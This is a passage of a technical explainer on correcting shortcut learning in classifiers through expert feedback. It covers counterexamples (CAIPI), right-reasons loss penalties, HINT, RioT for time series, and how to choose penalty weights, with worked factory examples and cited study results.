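Suppose an expert corrects 40 tagged defective boards among the factory's 1,000 images. Each correction yields five counterexamples, which adds 200 images of defective boards, 100 with a tag and 100 without. The rule "tag means defect" correctly classifies 950 of the original images and 100 of the new ones, so a model that uses only the tag would still be right on 87.5% of its training set (1,050 of 1,200), down from 95% before the corrections.

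The model that examined only solder joints scored 93%, so it now beats the tag rule if it does equally well on the counterexamples. But a network can combine both cues. If the joints give the right answer 93% of the time, whether or not a board is defective or tagged, they look sound on about 40 of the 575 tagged defective boards in the enlarged set (7%) and about 23 of the 25 tagged good ones (93%). So when the joints on a tagged board look sound, "defective" is still the better guess.

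The rule with the fewest errors rejects every board that has either a tag or a bad-looking joint. It scores about 94% on the enlarged set, slightly more than a rule that uses only the joints, so training still rewards the use of tags. On the new production line, where half the boards are defective and half carry tags at random, this rule would reject every tagged good board, and its accuracy would be 71.5%.

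More corrections of the same kind would not solve this problem, because they would add tagged defective boards while the number of tagged good boards stayed at 25. The expert needs to correct some of those 25 good boards as well. If eight of them yielded five counterexamples each, half of them again with the tag, there would be 45 tagged good boards, about 42 of which would look sound. That is slightly more than the 40 defective ones, so judging boards by the joints alone would now give the fewest errors.

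The original CAIPI would never collect those eight corrections. A model that relies on tags wrongly calls tagged good boards defective, and when a prediction is wrong, the expert only supplies a label. *CAIPI in Practice* (Slany, Ott et al., 2022) has experts correct the explanations of wrong predictions too. Any company looking for shortcuts should make the same change, because the model gets examples wrong when the shortcut fails.

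### Tests of counterexamples

Teso and Kersting added a shortcut to Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes, by putting a grey patch in one corner of every picture. The patch's shade depended on the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, a neural network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Accuracy rose to 82% with one counterexample per training picture, 85% with three and 86% with five. Accuracy on the training pictures fell from 98% to between 92% and 94%, as expected when a model stops using a shortcut.

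In this experiment, a program took the expert's place and corrected every training picture without error. One counterexample for each of the factory's 1,000 images would cut the tag rule's accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 87.5% after 40 corrections. The experiment shows that counterexamples can stop a model from relying on a shortcut, but it used far more corrections than an inspector could make by hand.

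Friedrich and colleagues also used simulated experts to compare six XIL methods on similar data. Counterexamples raised test accuracy from 58.3% to 87.7%, close to the 89.1% of a network that had never seen the patches. They also worked when the researchers introduced them after a network had learned the shortcut. But they required considerably more corrections than a method that penalises the model's gradients, which needed only a few dozen in one test.

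Counterexamples were also more sensitive to careless marking than the gradient penalty. When the simulated expert marked only the top half of each patch, the gain from counterexamples fell from 29.4 percentage points to 3.4, because the model could still infer the class from the other half. The gain from the gradient penalty fell only from 31.1 points to 24.2. An inspector who marks a tag for counterexamples should therefore cover all of it, with some margin.

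Teso and Kersting also ran a study with 17 students from an introductory deep learning course. The students watched three sessions in which a classifier learned a rule about tiny black-and-white images, and its predictions were identical in all three. Without explanations, 6 students believed it had learned the correct rule. When the explanations settled on the right pixels, 11 believed so, and when they didn't, only 2 believed so. This suggests that explanations can reduce unwarranted trust in a model. But the students made no corrections, so the study is not evidence that people can repair a model.

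Results on medical images are less encouraging. Slany and colleagues built an interface with a button for each of the three outcomes and a drawing mode for corrections, and trained a small network to tell chest scans from abdominal ones. They started with 100 labelled scans and added one per round for 100 rounds. They made counterexamples by keeping only the relevant part of a scan and resizing, rotating and moving it. Under CAIPI's original rule, the best accuracy in any round was 96.0% without counterexamples, 95.4% with one per correction, 94.5% with three and 96.8% with five.

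When experts also corrected the explanations of wrong predictions, the figures were 96.8%, 97.5%, 96.9% and 97.5%. The first figure in each series comes from a run without counterexamples, so those two runs followed the same procedure and differed by 0.8 points only by chance. Most of the other differences are small enough to be noise of this kind. The system matched a network trained on 14,000 scans (94.7%) while using only 200, but this was due to the selection of scans. Slany and colleagues point out that they had not planted a shortcut and that active learning alone left little room for improvement. Their study is therefore weak evidence against using counterexamples where a shortcut exists.

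Friedrich and colleagues ran a harder test on photographs of skin lesions, some of which have coloured patches beside the lesion. Counterexamples changed accuracy from 88.4% to 87.5% on test images without patches, and the heatmaps highlighted the patches about as much as before. None of the other XIL methods improved accuracy either, although several greatly reduced the highlighting. For real medical images, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, instead use a model that is explainable by design. It learns recognisable image parts, so a doctor can judge whole parts instead of patches of pixels.

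### Editing a model's features directly

When a model's inputs have names, an expert can change the model without counterexamples. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, an email-like program the researchers built that sorts messages into two folders. It shows users which words it relied on to sort each message, and they can add words, remove them or drag a bar to make a word count for more or less. Kulesza and colleagues call this explanatory debugging.

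The program uses naive Bayes, a simple classifier that estimates how probable each word is in each folder. For word *n* and folder *c*, the estimate is:

P(n | c) = (pₙ꜀ + Fₙ꜀) / Σₓ (pₓ꜀ + Fₓ꜀)

Here *F* is how often the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and *p* is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. Suppose the model uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in the hockey folder, and "goal" accounts for 3 of these. The probability of "goal" is then (1 + 3) / (10 + 40) = 8%. If a user drags the bar up until *p* is 11 for "goal", the probability becomes (11 + 3) / (20 + 40) = 23%. New training messages would gradually weaken the effect of this change, so the program rescales *p* as *F* grows.

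This design follows several principles that would also suit a session with a heatmap. Users should be able to undo a correction, because it may make the model worse. They should also see what each correction changed, so EluciDebug puts arrows beside every number that rises or falls and shades each message that changes folder. The program should always act on feedback, or people will stop giving it. CAIPI can easily break this last principle, because the next heatmap may still highlight a tag after an inspector has corrected 40 boards.

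To test the program, Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience half an hour to sort messages about hockey and baseball. The classifier started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version in which they could only label messages. On average, each person in the EluciDebug group labelled 47 messages and made about 61 changes to words, while each person in the other group labelled 182 messages. The EluciDebug group's classifiers reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the other group.

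However, the program normally used only a limited set of words. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the group that only labelled scored higher, with 0.94 against 0.87. Labels from a vibration analyst cost more than labels for hockey and baseball messages, which anyone can tell apart at a glance, so a company with few labels has more to gain from letting experts edit features.

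The EluciDebug group also scored 52% higher on a test of how well they understood the classifier (15.8 against 10.4 out of 24), but the researchers gave only that group a display of important words to use during the test, which weakens the comparison. The study shows that ordinary users can steer a simple text classifier efficiently. Because it had no planted shortcut, it doesn't show that they would find a misleading word and remove it.

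### Choosing which examples to show

Either the program chooses the examples in a session, as in CAIPI, or the user does, as in EluciDebug. Programs usually choose examples on which the model is uncertain. Parise and Mac Namee, in *Explainable Interactive Machine Learning Medical Image Analysis* (2024), compared rules for choosing such examples on five sets of medical images, using simulated labels. With a large network, choosing images whose two most likely classes were nearly tied raised a score for accuracy over the whole session from 0.80, with random choice, to 0.86 on a pneumonia dataset. On a fracture dataset, it was slightly worse than random choice.

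Models can be confident when they use a shortcut, so a random sample would be better for finding one. Almost half the factory's images show tagged defective boards, so an expert would see one within a few examples. But if a shortcut affects only 1% of images, a random sample of 40 has a 67% chance of missing it. The expert would need to look at about 300 images to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

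No correction method helps if the shortcut never appears in the session. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, states that people must be aware of a shortcut before they can remove it. Teso and colleagues add that even faithful explanations can leave people too optimistic about a model if the chosen examples don't cover its full range of behaviour. They also found no research on when a program should ask for a corrected explanation and when a label is enough. Until such research exists, engineers should sample separately from each production line, shift and camera, because shortcuts often come from local habits like the repair worker's.

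### Is this just active learning?

Engineers sometimes use explanations only to decide what data to collect next. Nguyen and Ghose argue in *Are Good Explainers Secretly Human-in-the-Loop Active Learners?* (2023) that this is active learning in which a person is part of the query strategy, the rule that picks examples for labelling. In their example, an engineer sees that a model classified a sarcastic one-star restaurant review as positive because of the word "like". The engineer finds more such reviews, sends them to annotators and retrains the model.

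Nguyen and Ghose replace the engineer with a formula so that they can test the idea without people. It looks for pairs of examples with similar explanations but different predictions. If *Aᵢⱼ* is the similarity of two explanations and *Bᵢⱼ* is 1 when the predictions differ and 0 when they agree, the priority of example *i* is:

Cᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ

If an example has similarities of 0.7 and 0.8 to two examples with the opposite prediction, its priority is the sum, 1.5. The program then sends annotators the unlabelled examples that most resemble the high-priority ones. On one sentiment dataset, this method did better than two standard active learning strategies. However, those strategies were not significantly better than random choice, and the experiment had only four runs.

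The formula would also fail to detect the paper tag. If a model uses only tags, two boards get different predictions only when one has a tag and the other doesn't. Their explanations then have no tag in common, so *A* is zero for every pair the formula counts. A human inspector would notice the tag on the first heatmap. A person looking at explanations has many reasons to be suspicious of a model, and the formula covers only one of them.

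The argument is sound as long as people use explanations only to choose examples, because the model then learns only from labels. It fails once people correct the explanations, as another of Teso and Kersting's experiments shows. They made small coloured images that a model could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Every image satisfied both rules or neither, so labels from that set could not reveal which rule the expert had in mind. When the simulated expert also corrected the explanations, a linear model designed to use few features moved towards whichever rule the corrections supported, though a similar model without that design hardly responded.

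Counterexamples are labelled examples too, but the program creates them from the expert's knowledge that part of the image is irrelevant, and they may not exist in the pool. In the factory, 50 boards break the pattern, so an inspector who had noticed the tag could ask for more boards like those, and ordinary labels might be enough. But if the repair worker had tagged every defective board and no good ones, labelling more boards from that line would not help.

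### When counterexamples go wrong

Counterexamples can be so unrealistic that they teach the model little about real inputs. Slany and colleagues suspected their own method had this problem, as it produced scans with body parts in odd positions while the test scans were roughly centred. Editing can also create a new shortcut. If a program replaces tags with blurred rectangles only on defective boards, blur becomes a perfect sign of a defect, so engineers should edit good boards in the same way.

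Slany (2025), in *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, proposes generating counterexamples with models that have learned what realistic data look like. This improved results on images and made the method usable on tables. His mathematical analysis of random forests (large collections of decision trees) shows that counterexamples make the model's decisions more likely to change, but not necessarily for the better. In simulations, he could separate helpful from unhelpful counterexamples by checking whether the original example was typical of the data. A filter based on this check excludes outliers as sources of counterexamples, which is sensible for measurement errors but might also exclude the rare boards for which a shortcut fails.

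Slany also describes "catastrophic feedback forgetting", in which corrections carry too little weight to affect the finished model's predictions. The example with 40 corrected boards comes close to this. Engineers can make more copies of each correction or give the copies more weight in training, but they should check the class balance first. In that example, extra weight on defective boards would have made the tag more useful.

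Some cues can't be cut out of an input. If the camera on one line gives every photograph a slight yellow tint, an expert has no region to mark. Once the expert has told engineers that colour is irrelevant, though, they could vary the colour of every training image at random. If the tag covers the damaged joint, removing it means inventing what lies underneath. Other shortcuts depend on an object's shape or on how objects relate to each other. Teso and colleagues describe work in which correcting pixels could not remove such a shortcut but correcting named concepts could. An expert might then specify, for example, that the model should never use the shape of a certain object.

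### When to stop

Slany and colleagues stopped after a fixed 100 rounds. This limits how much of an expert's time is needed but doesn't show whether the corrections worked. CAIPI can also stop when the model is good enough, which is easy to misjudge. On the factory's held-out images, the tag rule scores higher than the model that examines only joints, so the score would fall as the corrections took effect. A team that relied on this score might go back to the worse model.

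Editing tags in photographs can confirm a suspicion raised by a heatmap, and it also gives a better measure of progress. Engineers can set aside photographs of a few hundred boards before the session, add or remove a tag in each, and count how often the model's answer changes. They should use different images from those the expert corrected, and preferably also photograph some real boards with and without a tag, because the model might only have learned to recognise edited pictures.

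Even a perfect result on this test covers only the cue the expert has found. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised a model for using the coloured patches beside skin lesions, its heatmaps showed another possible shortcut, the dark corners of the photographs. They suggest letting the program and the expert exchange explanations and corrections several times before each revision. It is reasonable to stop when changing the known cues no longer changes the outputs and a new random batch of heatmaps shows no other shortcuts.

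## Correcting a model through its loss function

Engineers can add a penalty to the loss instead of changing the training data with counterexamples. The penalty grows when the model's explanation relies on something an expert has ruled out. The expert still marks the paper tag on a heatmap. The engineers turn each mark into a mask, a grid the size of the photograph with a 1 at every pixel the model should ignore and a 0 everywhere else.

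### The right-reasons loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the loss on which many later penalties build. It has three terms:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here *n* counts the training examples, *k* the classes and *j* the inputs, such as pixels.

- The first term is for right answers. It is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The label *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and *ŷ* is the probability the model gives each class, so the term is large when the correct class gets a low probability.
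- The second term is for right reasons. The derivative is the gradient of the logarithms of the model's probabilities with respect to pixel *j*. The mask *A* removes every pixel the expert didn't mark, so only the gradients on the tag count.
- The third term keeps the model's adjustable numbers, *θ*, small. Engineers often add this term anyway, and it has nothing to do with the expert.

The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

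The logarithm in the second term keeps the penalty from almost vanishing when the model is confident. In a model with two classes, the derivative is (1 − 2*p*) × *s*, where *p* is the probability of "defective" and *s* is the pixel's effect on the model's underlying score. On boards where the model gives one class a probability of 95%, the squared penalty is 0.81 × *s*². A penalty on the gradient of the probability itself would be only about 0.002 × *s*² on these boards, which are often the ones where the model uses a shortcut.

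Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant inputs because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients on relevant inputs should be. They also needed an explanation fast enough to recompute for every image at every training step. On images of digits, computing a gradient took 0.000045 seconds on a laptop, while LIME took 1.54 seconds.

The main test used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that scored 96% on ordinary digits scored only 55% on these test images, although it got 99.6% of the training images right. With masks over the squares, its test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

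That experiment used a mask for every image. In another, on small coloured pictures that fitted two rules equally well, switching the network from one rule to the other took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the images. But 50 masks were enough when every training batch included some images with masks. A company with few corrections should therefore include some in every batch.

Engineers can use the loss even when nobody has identified a shortcut. They train a model, mask the inputs with the largest gradients, and train a second model that must classify the images another way. They repeat this until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing, and an expert then chooses among the models. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the ordinary accuracy. In the factory, the first model might use tags and the second might use solder joints, but only an expert could say which was right.

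### A linear model with two cues

Suppose two models score each board as *w*₁ × crack + *w*₂ × tag − 2 and call it defective if the score is positive. One has weights (1, 3) and the other (3, 1). The tag agrees with the label on 95% of boards and the crack on 93%, and their errors are unrelated.

Both models give a score of 2 to a board with both cues and −2 to a board with neither. They differ only when the cues disagree, where the first model follows the tag and the second follows the crack. The average cross-entropy is 0.20 for the first and 0.22 for the second, so ordinary training slightly favors the model that follows the tag. The third term of the loss is the same for both models, because 1² + 3² equals 3² + 1².

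The gradient of the score with respect to the tag is *w*₂. A penalty of 0.1 × *w*₂² therefore adds 0.9 to the first model's loss and 0.1 to the second's, for totals of 1.10 and 0.32. Training now selects the second model, which uses cracks.

This model scores 93% on the held-out images, compared with 95% for the other model. On the second production line, it still scores 93%, while the other model falls to 50%.

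One mask would be enough in a linear model because *w*₂ is the same for every board. The masked board could be either defective or good. By contrast, the 40 corrections that produced counterexamples failed because they were all on defective boards. A neural network needs more masks because its gradient on the tag can be small for one board and large for another.

### Rewarding the right region

Sometimes there is no region to penalise because the shortcut is in the wording of the question. For example, a model that answers questions about pictures may answer "yellow" whenever someone asks about the colour of bananas, whatever the picture shows. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) instead reward a model for using the regions that people consider relevant.

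HINT uses maps of the image regions that people relied on to answer a question. These maps covered about 6% of the training data and came from people who sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer. HINT compares the regions in pairs. If people ranked the bananas as more important than the fruit stand, but the model's gradients give the bananas 0.2 and the stand 0.5, HINT adds the difference, 0.3, to the loss. Pairs that match the human order add nothing. HINT compares rankings because the human scores run from 0 to 1 and the gradients have no fixed scale.

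Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.7% on a test where the common answers differ from those in training, and from 62.9% to 63.4% on the ordinary test. Supervising the model's attention weights, which set how much each region of the picture contributes to later layers, did not raise accuracy on the first test (39.4%), because those layers could still produce answers without using the picture.

The human maps may not have caused the improvement. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the experiment with maps that pointed to irrelevant regions and with random maps. Their uncorrected model scored 40.1%. HINT raised this to 48.2% with human maps, 48.0% with irrelevant ones and 48.1% with random ones. A crude penalty that pushed the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero raised it to 48.9%.

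Shrestha and colleagues concluded that all these methods disrupt training enough that the model forgets the common answers. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and human maps. Accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 64.4% to 61.3% when they tuned the model only on pictures with maps.

This control is worth copying for any company that uses a penalty or a reward. It requires no expert time, because engineers only have to train the model once more with random masks of the same size as the expert's. If accuracy improves as much as it did with the expert's masks, the expert's knowledge made no difference.

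### Correcting named concepts

With a concept-based model, the expert can correct a property instead of a set of pixels. The mask then marks the forbidden concepts, and the same penalty applies to the gradient of the output with respect to each of their scores. If the second module is a weighted sum, this gradient is the concept's weight, so engineers can set it to zero directly.

One such correction applies to every image, wherever in the image the object appears. But an expert can rule out a tag this way only if "tag present" is on the list of concepts.

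The first module can undo the correction. Suppose its score for "cracked joint" rises by 0.6 whenever a tag is present, because cracked boards in the training data usually had one. If the second module multiplies that score by 3, the tag still adds 1.8 to the board's total, even if the weight on "tag present" is zero. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) cites work on concept-based models as evidence that constraining the visible explanation doesn't necessarily constrain the predictor. Engineers can check for this by editing the tag out of photographs and comparing the concept scores. If the "cracked joint" score changes, they can apply the right-reasons penalty to it at the tag's pixels.

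### Corrections in time and frequency

In a vibration signal, a shortcut may be a stretch of the recording or a hum that runs throughout. *Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024), partly funded by EXPLAIN, introduces RioT, a method for correcting models that rely on either kind of shortcut. RioT uses a slightly modified form of integrated gradients to give every time step an attribution. A forecast has many future values, so RioT averages the attributions over all of them to give the expert one explanation.

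If the expert marks a stretch of time, RioT penalises the squared attributions in it:

L(time) = (1/D) Σ (e(x) × a(x))²

Here *D* is the number of recordings, *e* the attributions and *a* the mask. This is the right-reasons term with a different explanation method.

A hum has no start or end to mark, and masking the whole recording would leave the model nothing to use. RioT therefore applies a Fourier transform to the attributions, which expresses them as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The expert marks frequencies, and the penalty is the squared size of the components at those frequencies. For example, if a model multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results, the 50-hertz component of those weights determines its response to a 50-hertz hum. Shrinking that component to zero removes the response without hiding any moment of the recording. RioT's attributions also depend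 on the size of the readings, so their components match the model's response to each frequency only approximately.

Kraus and colleagues tested RioT on recordings from a high-speed press that makes metal parts. The model had to predict whether a run was defective. The press's speed doesn't affect quality, but it changes the measured forces. Normal and defective runs in the training data had different speeds, so a network could use speed as a shortcut. An expert marked the parts of the curve that vary with speed. Without corrections, a network reached an accuracy of 0.66 on test data where speed didn't predict defects. Penalising the network for relying on two marked regions raised this to 0.78, and using four regions raised it to 0.82. A network trained on data without the shortcut reached 0.95, so correcting four regions recovered just over half of the lost accuracy.

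The other experiments used planted shortcuts and masks from a program. These results are for one of the two classifiers and one of the three forecasting models in the study:

| Test | Trained without the shortcut | Shortcut, no correction | Shortcut, with RioT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine faults, shortcut in time (accuracy) | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Sleep recordings, shortcut in time (accuracy) | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
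| Sleep recordings, shortcut in frequency (accuracy) | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Energy forecasts, shortcut in time (squared error) | 0.26 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| Transformer temperature forecasts, shortcut in frequency (squared error) | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

In the energy forecasts, the error on the training data rose from 0.28 to 0.53 as the test error fell, because the shortcut no longer helped. With RioT, masking just 5% of the examples in the machine-fault and energy data gave much better results than masking none, and having up to 10% of the marks wrong made the results only slightly worse. One mask can also work for many recordings if the shortcut is always in the same place. The press data are stronger evidence for industry because nobody planted the shortcut, but the model's recovery on them was less complete.

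### Six methods compared in 2022

The comparison by Friedrich and colleagues was the first to run penalties, a reward and counterexamples on the same data. Four of the methods were penalties that differed only in the explanation they acted on. Besides plain gradients and GradCAM, these were influence functions and contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into a part due to the marked region and a part due to the rest. Test accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

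| Method | Digits with squares | Clothing with squares | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Trained without the shortcut | 98.8 | 89.1 | not available |
| Penalty on plain gradients | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Penalty on GradCAM | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Penalty on influence functions | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
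| Reward (HINT) | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

The original right-reasons loss did as well as any of its successors. HINT failed completely on the clothing images, probably because a model can get HINT's reward for using the shirt while still using the square.

Friedrich and colleagues also ran a control with masks in arbitrary places. On digits, the penalty on contextual decomposition gained 17.8 points with these masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so its gain depended little on whether the masks covered the shortcut. The penalty on influence functions lost 22.1 points with arbitrary masks. The penalty on plain gradients gained 3.3 points with arbitrary masks and 19.9 with correct ones, which suggests that most of its improvement came from the corrections.

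The heatmaps improved more than the accuracy. The researchers measured how much of the shortcut's area a heatmap highlighted. On skin lesions, where the shortcut was coloured patches, the penalty on GradCAM cut this share from 35.2% to 0.9% in GradCAM's own heatmaps, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. The researchers count the cleaner heatmaps as a success in themselves, but that standard is too lenient for a company looking for shortcuts, because neither the heatmap score nor the accuracy shows whether the network still responds to the patches.

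### Newer penalties and the cost in accuracy

Where a network's output has levelled off, its gradient with respect to an input is near zero even if the output depends on that input, so penalising the gradient has little effect. Suppose the output depends only on how dark the tag area is, and jumps from "good" to "defective" at a medium grey. Real boards have either a dark tag or none, so the gradient is near zero on all of them, and the right-reasons term does little to correct the network's reliance on the tag.

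Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by penalising the largest gradient among images that are within a set distance of the original and differ from it only in the masked pixels. In the example, a wide enough search would reach the medium grey and find the jump. Finding the true maximum is intractable for large networks, so they propose three approximations, which try random changes, search step by step for the worst change, or compute an upper limit on the gradient.

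They report average accuracy across groups of images and accuracy on the worst group, which is usually where the shortcut fails. On skin lesions, the original loss raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but cut the average from 82.0% to 72.5%. The version with random changes reached 78.2% on the worst group and 87.3% on average. On microscope images of plants, the version with an upper limit raised worst-group accuracy from 52.5% to 82.3% and the average from 70.8% to 82.7%. Correcting the model therefore doesn't have to reduce average accuracy. The original loss reduced it partly by making the network less sensitive to everything, including the lesion.

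Results on a messier task are weaker. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) trained networks to label people in photographs as male or female, and the networks can use the background as a shortcut in this task. They had 1,830 photographs and used each person's outline as simulated feedback, treating everything outside it as irrelevant. The outline included clothes, so the corrections couldn't remove stereotypes about dress.

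The uncorrected network was 74.6% accurate. With the right-reasons loss, accuracy fell to between 68.4% and 72.4%, depending on the explanation method and the choice of examples. CAIPI's counterexamples gave the best focus on the person when the researchers made five for each corrected image, but accuracy fell to 66.1%. With one counterexample per image, accuracy was 75.4%, which means the network classified only one or two more test photographs correctly than before. The best combination of counterexamples and penalty kept accuracy at 74.9% and reduced the background's share of the heatmap from 74% to 54%.

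Satriani and colleagues also report a fairer division of errors. In the run with the best focus, women's share of the misclassified people fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. But errors rose for both sexes, from about 12 to 16 per 100 test photographs on men and from about 14 to 18 on women. The test photographs came from the same source as the training ones, so the background still helped the network classify them. The study therefore can't show whether accuracy fell because the network stopped using a shortcut or because the correction damaged it. Testing on photographs with swapped backgrounds would have distinguished these explanations.

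### Choosing between penalties and counterexamples

Penalties usually need fewer corrections than counterexamples, and they avoid the risk that an edited patch becomes a new shortcut.

Counterexamples need a margin around the tag, but with a penalty, a mark that is too large does more harm than one that is too small. Ghitu and colleagues shifted, shrank and enlarged their masks. They found that enlarging did the most damage, because it also suppresses pixels the model needs, and that shrinking had little effect. If an inspector is unsure where a tag ends and a solder joint begins, the smaller outline is safer for a penalty.

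Penalties require more access to the model than counterexamples do, which work with any model that someone can retrain on new data. To add a penalty, engineers must be able to compute the model's gradients and change its loss. This rules out random forests and most models that a supplier trains for a customer.

The amount of computation needed depends on how the correction is made. With a penalty, each training step must calculate how the gradient would change if the model's weights changed. Kraus and colleagues found this manageable even for large models, but Friedrich and colleagues found that influence functions made training slow and unstable. Counterexamples make the training set larger. Five for each of 40 corrections add 200 images to the factory's 1,000, which makes each pass through the data 20% longer. Five for every image would make each pass six times as long.

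When the model is a neural network and experts can outline the cue it should ignore, it makes sense to start with the penalty and add counterexamples if the model still relies on that cue in tests.

### Setting the penalty weight

Engineers normally choose the multiplier λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best held-out accuracy. This fails in the factory because the held-out images contain the same tags, so the method would favour a value near zero. In the linear example, the two models' squared tag weights differ by 8 and their fit terms by 0.02, so with a multiplier below 0.0025 the tag model would still have the lower total loss.

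Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. In their test, a value that was off by a factor of ten made little difference, but at much higher values the network did no better than guessing. A company can also choose λ₁ using a small set of photographs in which engineers have randomly added or removed tags.

If the weight is too low, editing the tag will still change many of the model's answers. If it is too high, accuracy falls even on the training images, including those without tags. Engineers should then edit the solder joints as well, because a model whose answers change with neither the tag nor the joints has become insensitive to everything. This nearly happened with the original loss on Ghitu and colleagues' skin lesion images.

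### When the model moves to another shortcut

A penalty removes one cue without specifying what the model should use instead. Kraus and colleagues showed the consequence by planting two shortcuts in the sleep recordings, one in time and one in frequency. The uncorrected network had a test accuracy of 0.10. Correcting only the time shortcut raised this to 0.24, correcting only the frequency shortcut lowered it to 0.04, and correcting both raised it to 0.48.

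Training accuracy revealed the problem. It stayed at 0.94 or above after either correction alone, although a network trained on clean recordings reached only 0.68. With both corrections, it fell to 0.47, about the same as the test accuracy. When a model stays almost perfect on its training data after losing a strong cue, engineers should suspect that it is relying on another.

A new batch of heatmaps may reveal this, but editing the tag won't. For the press, the heatmaps made after the first correction highlighted more regions that the model should have ignored, and masking those regions gave the second improvement. Data from another production line are an even better test because they can expose a shortcut nobody has thought of.

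### When only the explanation changes

The penalty acts on the explanation, so training can satisfy it by changing the explanation more than it changes the model. The heatmap then no longer highlights the tag, even though the tag still affects the output.

To detect this, Dembinsky and colleagues placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. They then compared penalties on attributions with a method that uses the same masks to make extra training images showing only the clothing.

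The penalties increased the share of the heatmap on the clothing by an average of up to 14 percentage points, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer predicted the answer. The extra images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but changed the heatmaps less. No method worked reliably against the tint, which a mask cannot separate from the clothing.

These gains are far smaller than those on digits with grey squares. One likely reason is that the earlier masks covered only the square, while these penalised everything outside the object. The networks were also larger. A company whose experts outline the product rather than the shortcut should probably expect results closer to these.

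Dembinsky and colleagues also tested what the networks relied on by showing them images with only the clothing and others with only the shortcut, then subtracting the second accuracy from the first. For example, a network that scores 60% on clothing alone and 90% on the shortcut alone gets −30 and still depends mainly on the shortcut. The extra images improved this difference more reliably than the penalties did, especially for squares and strongly predictive backgrounds. In the factory, engineers could show the model boards with the tag covered, then bare boards with only the tag. If it still calls the bare boards defective, it may be relying on the tag even if its heatmap looks clean.

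Checking with a second explanation method gives a quicker warning that a correction may not have worked. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised plain gradients on the clothing images, the highlighted share of the grey square fell from 25.0% to zero in gradient heatmaps, but only from 57.6% to 27.4% in LIME's. That network had recovered its accuracy, so disagreement between methods doesn't prove that the shortcut remains. But because the methods can disagree, engineers shouldn't use the explanation they trained against as evidence that the correction worked.

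Tests of faithfulness can't settle the question either, because a heatmap that highlights the tag is faithful if the model uses the tag. In several of Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, faithfulness fell even as the networks came to rely more on the clothing.

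## Getting reliable feedback from experts

In most tests of penalties and counterexamples, the corrections came from a program that had been given the shortcut's location. Real inspectors get tired, overlook things, disagree with each other and have other work to do. A company should therefore account for both the errors in their answers and the cost of collecting them.

### Gain per correction

Label efficiency is the performance a model gains per correction. If *A*(*k*) is the accuracy after *k* corrections, it is:

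E(k) = (A(k) − A(0)) / k

Suppose 40 masks raise a model's accuracy on boards with randomly placed tags from 50% to 80%, and another 40 raise it to 86%. The first 40 add an average of 0.75 percentage points each and the next 40 only 0.15, so engineers need the whole curve of accuracy against number of masks rather than a single figure. Friedrich and colleagues produced such curves by training models with different numbers of randomly drawn masks and comparing their test accuracy. The six methods ended at different accuracies, so the one that improves fastest isn't always the best choice for a company that can collect more corrections.

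The choice of test data matters even more. If label efficiency were measured on the factory's own held-out images, where the tag rule scores highest, it would be negative even for corrections that worked.

Corrections also take different amounts of time. If a mask takes half a minute, the first 40 masks take 20 minutes and raise accuracy by 1.5 points per minute. If 100 labels at five seconds each raise accuracy by 10 points, they add 0.1 points per label, or 1.2 points per minute. Masks then add more than seven times as much accuracy as labels per correction, but only 25% more per minute. Kulesza and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of EluciDebug by giving both groups half an hour, so they didn't have to decide how many labels a change to a word was worth.

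In published work, the number of corrections a model needs ranges from a few dozen masks to one or more counterexamples per training image. Nearly all of these figures come from experiments with simulated experts, so a company should treat them as minimums.

### Missing and wrong corrections

Friedrich and colleagues also tested poor corrections: half masks, arbitrary masks that cover neither the shortcut nor the object, and empty masks that mark nothing. Ideally, empty and arbitrary masks would not change a model's accuracy.

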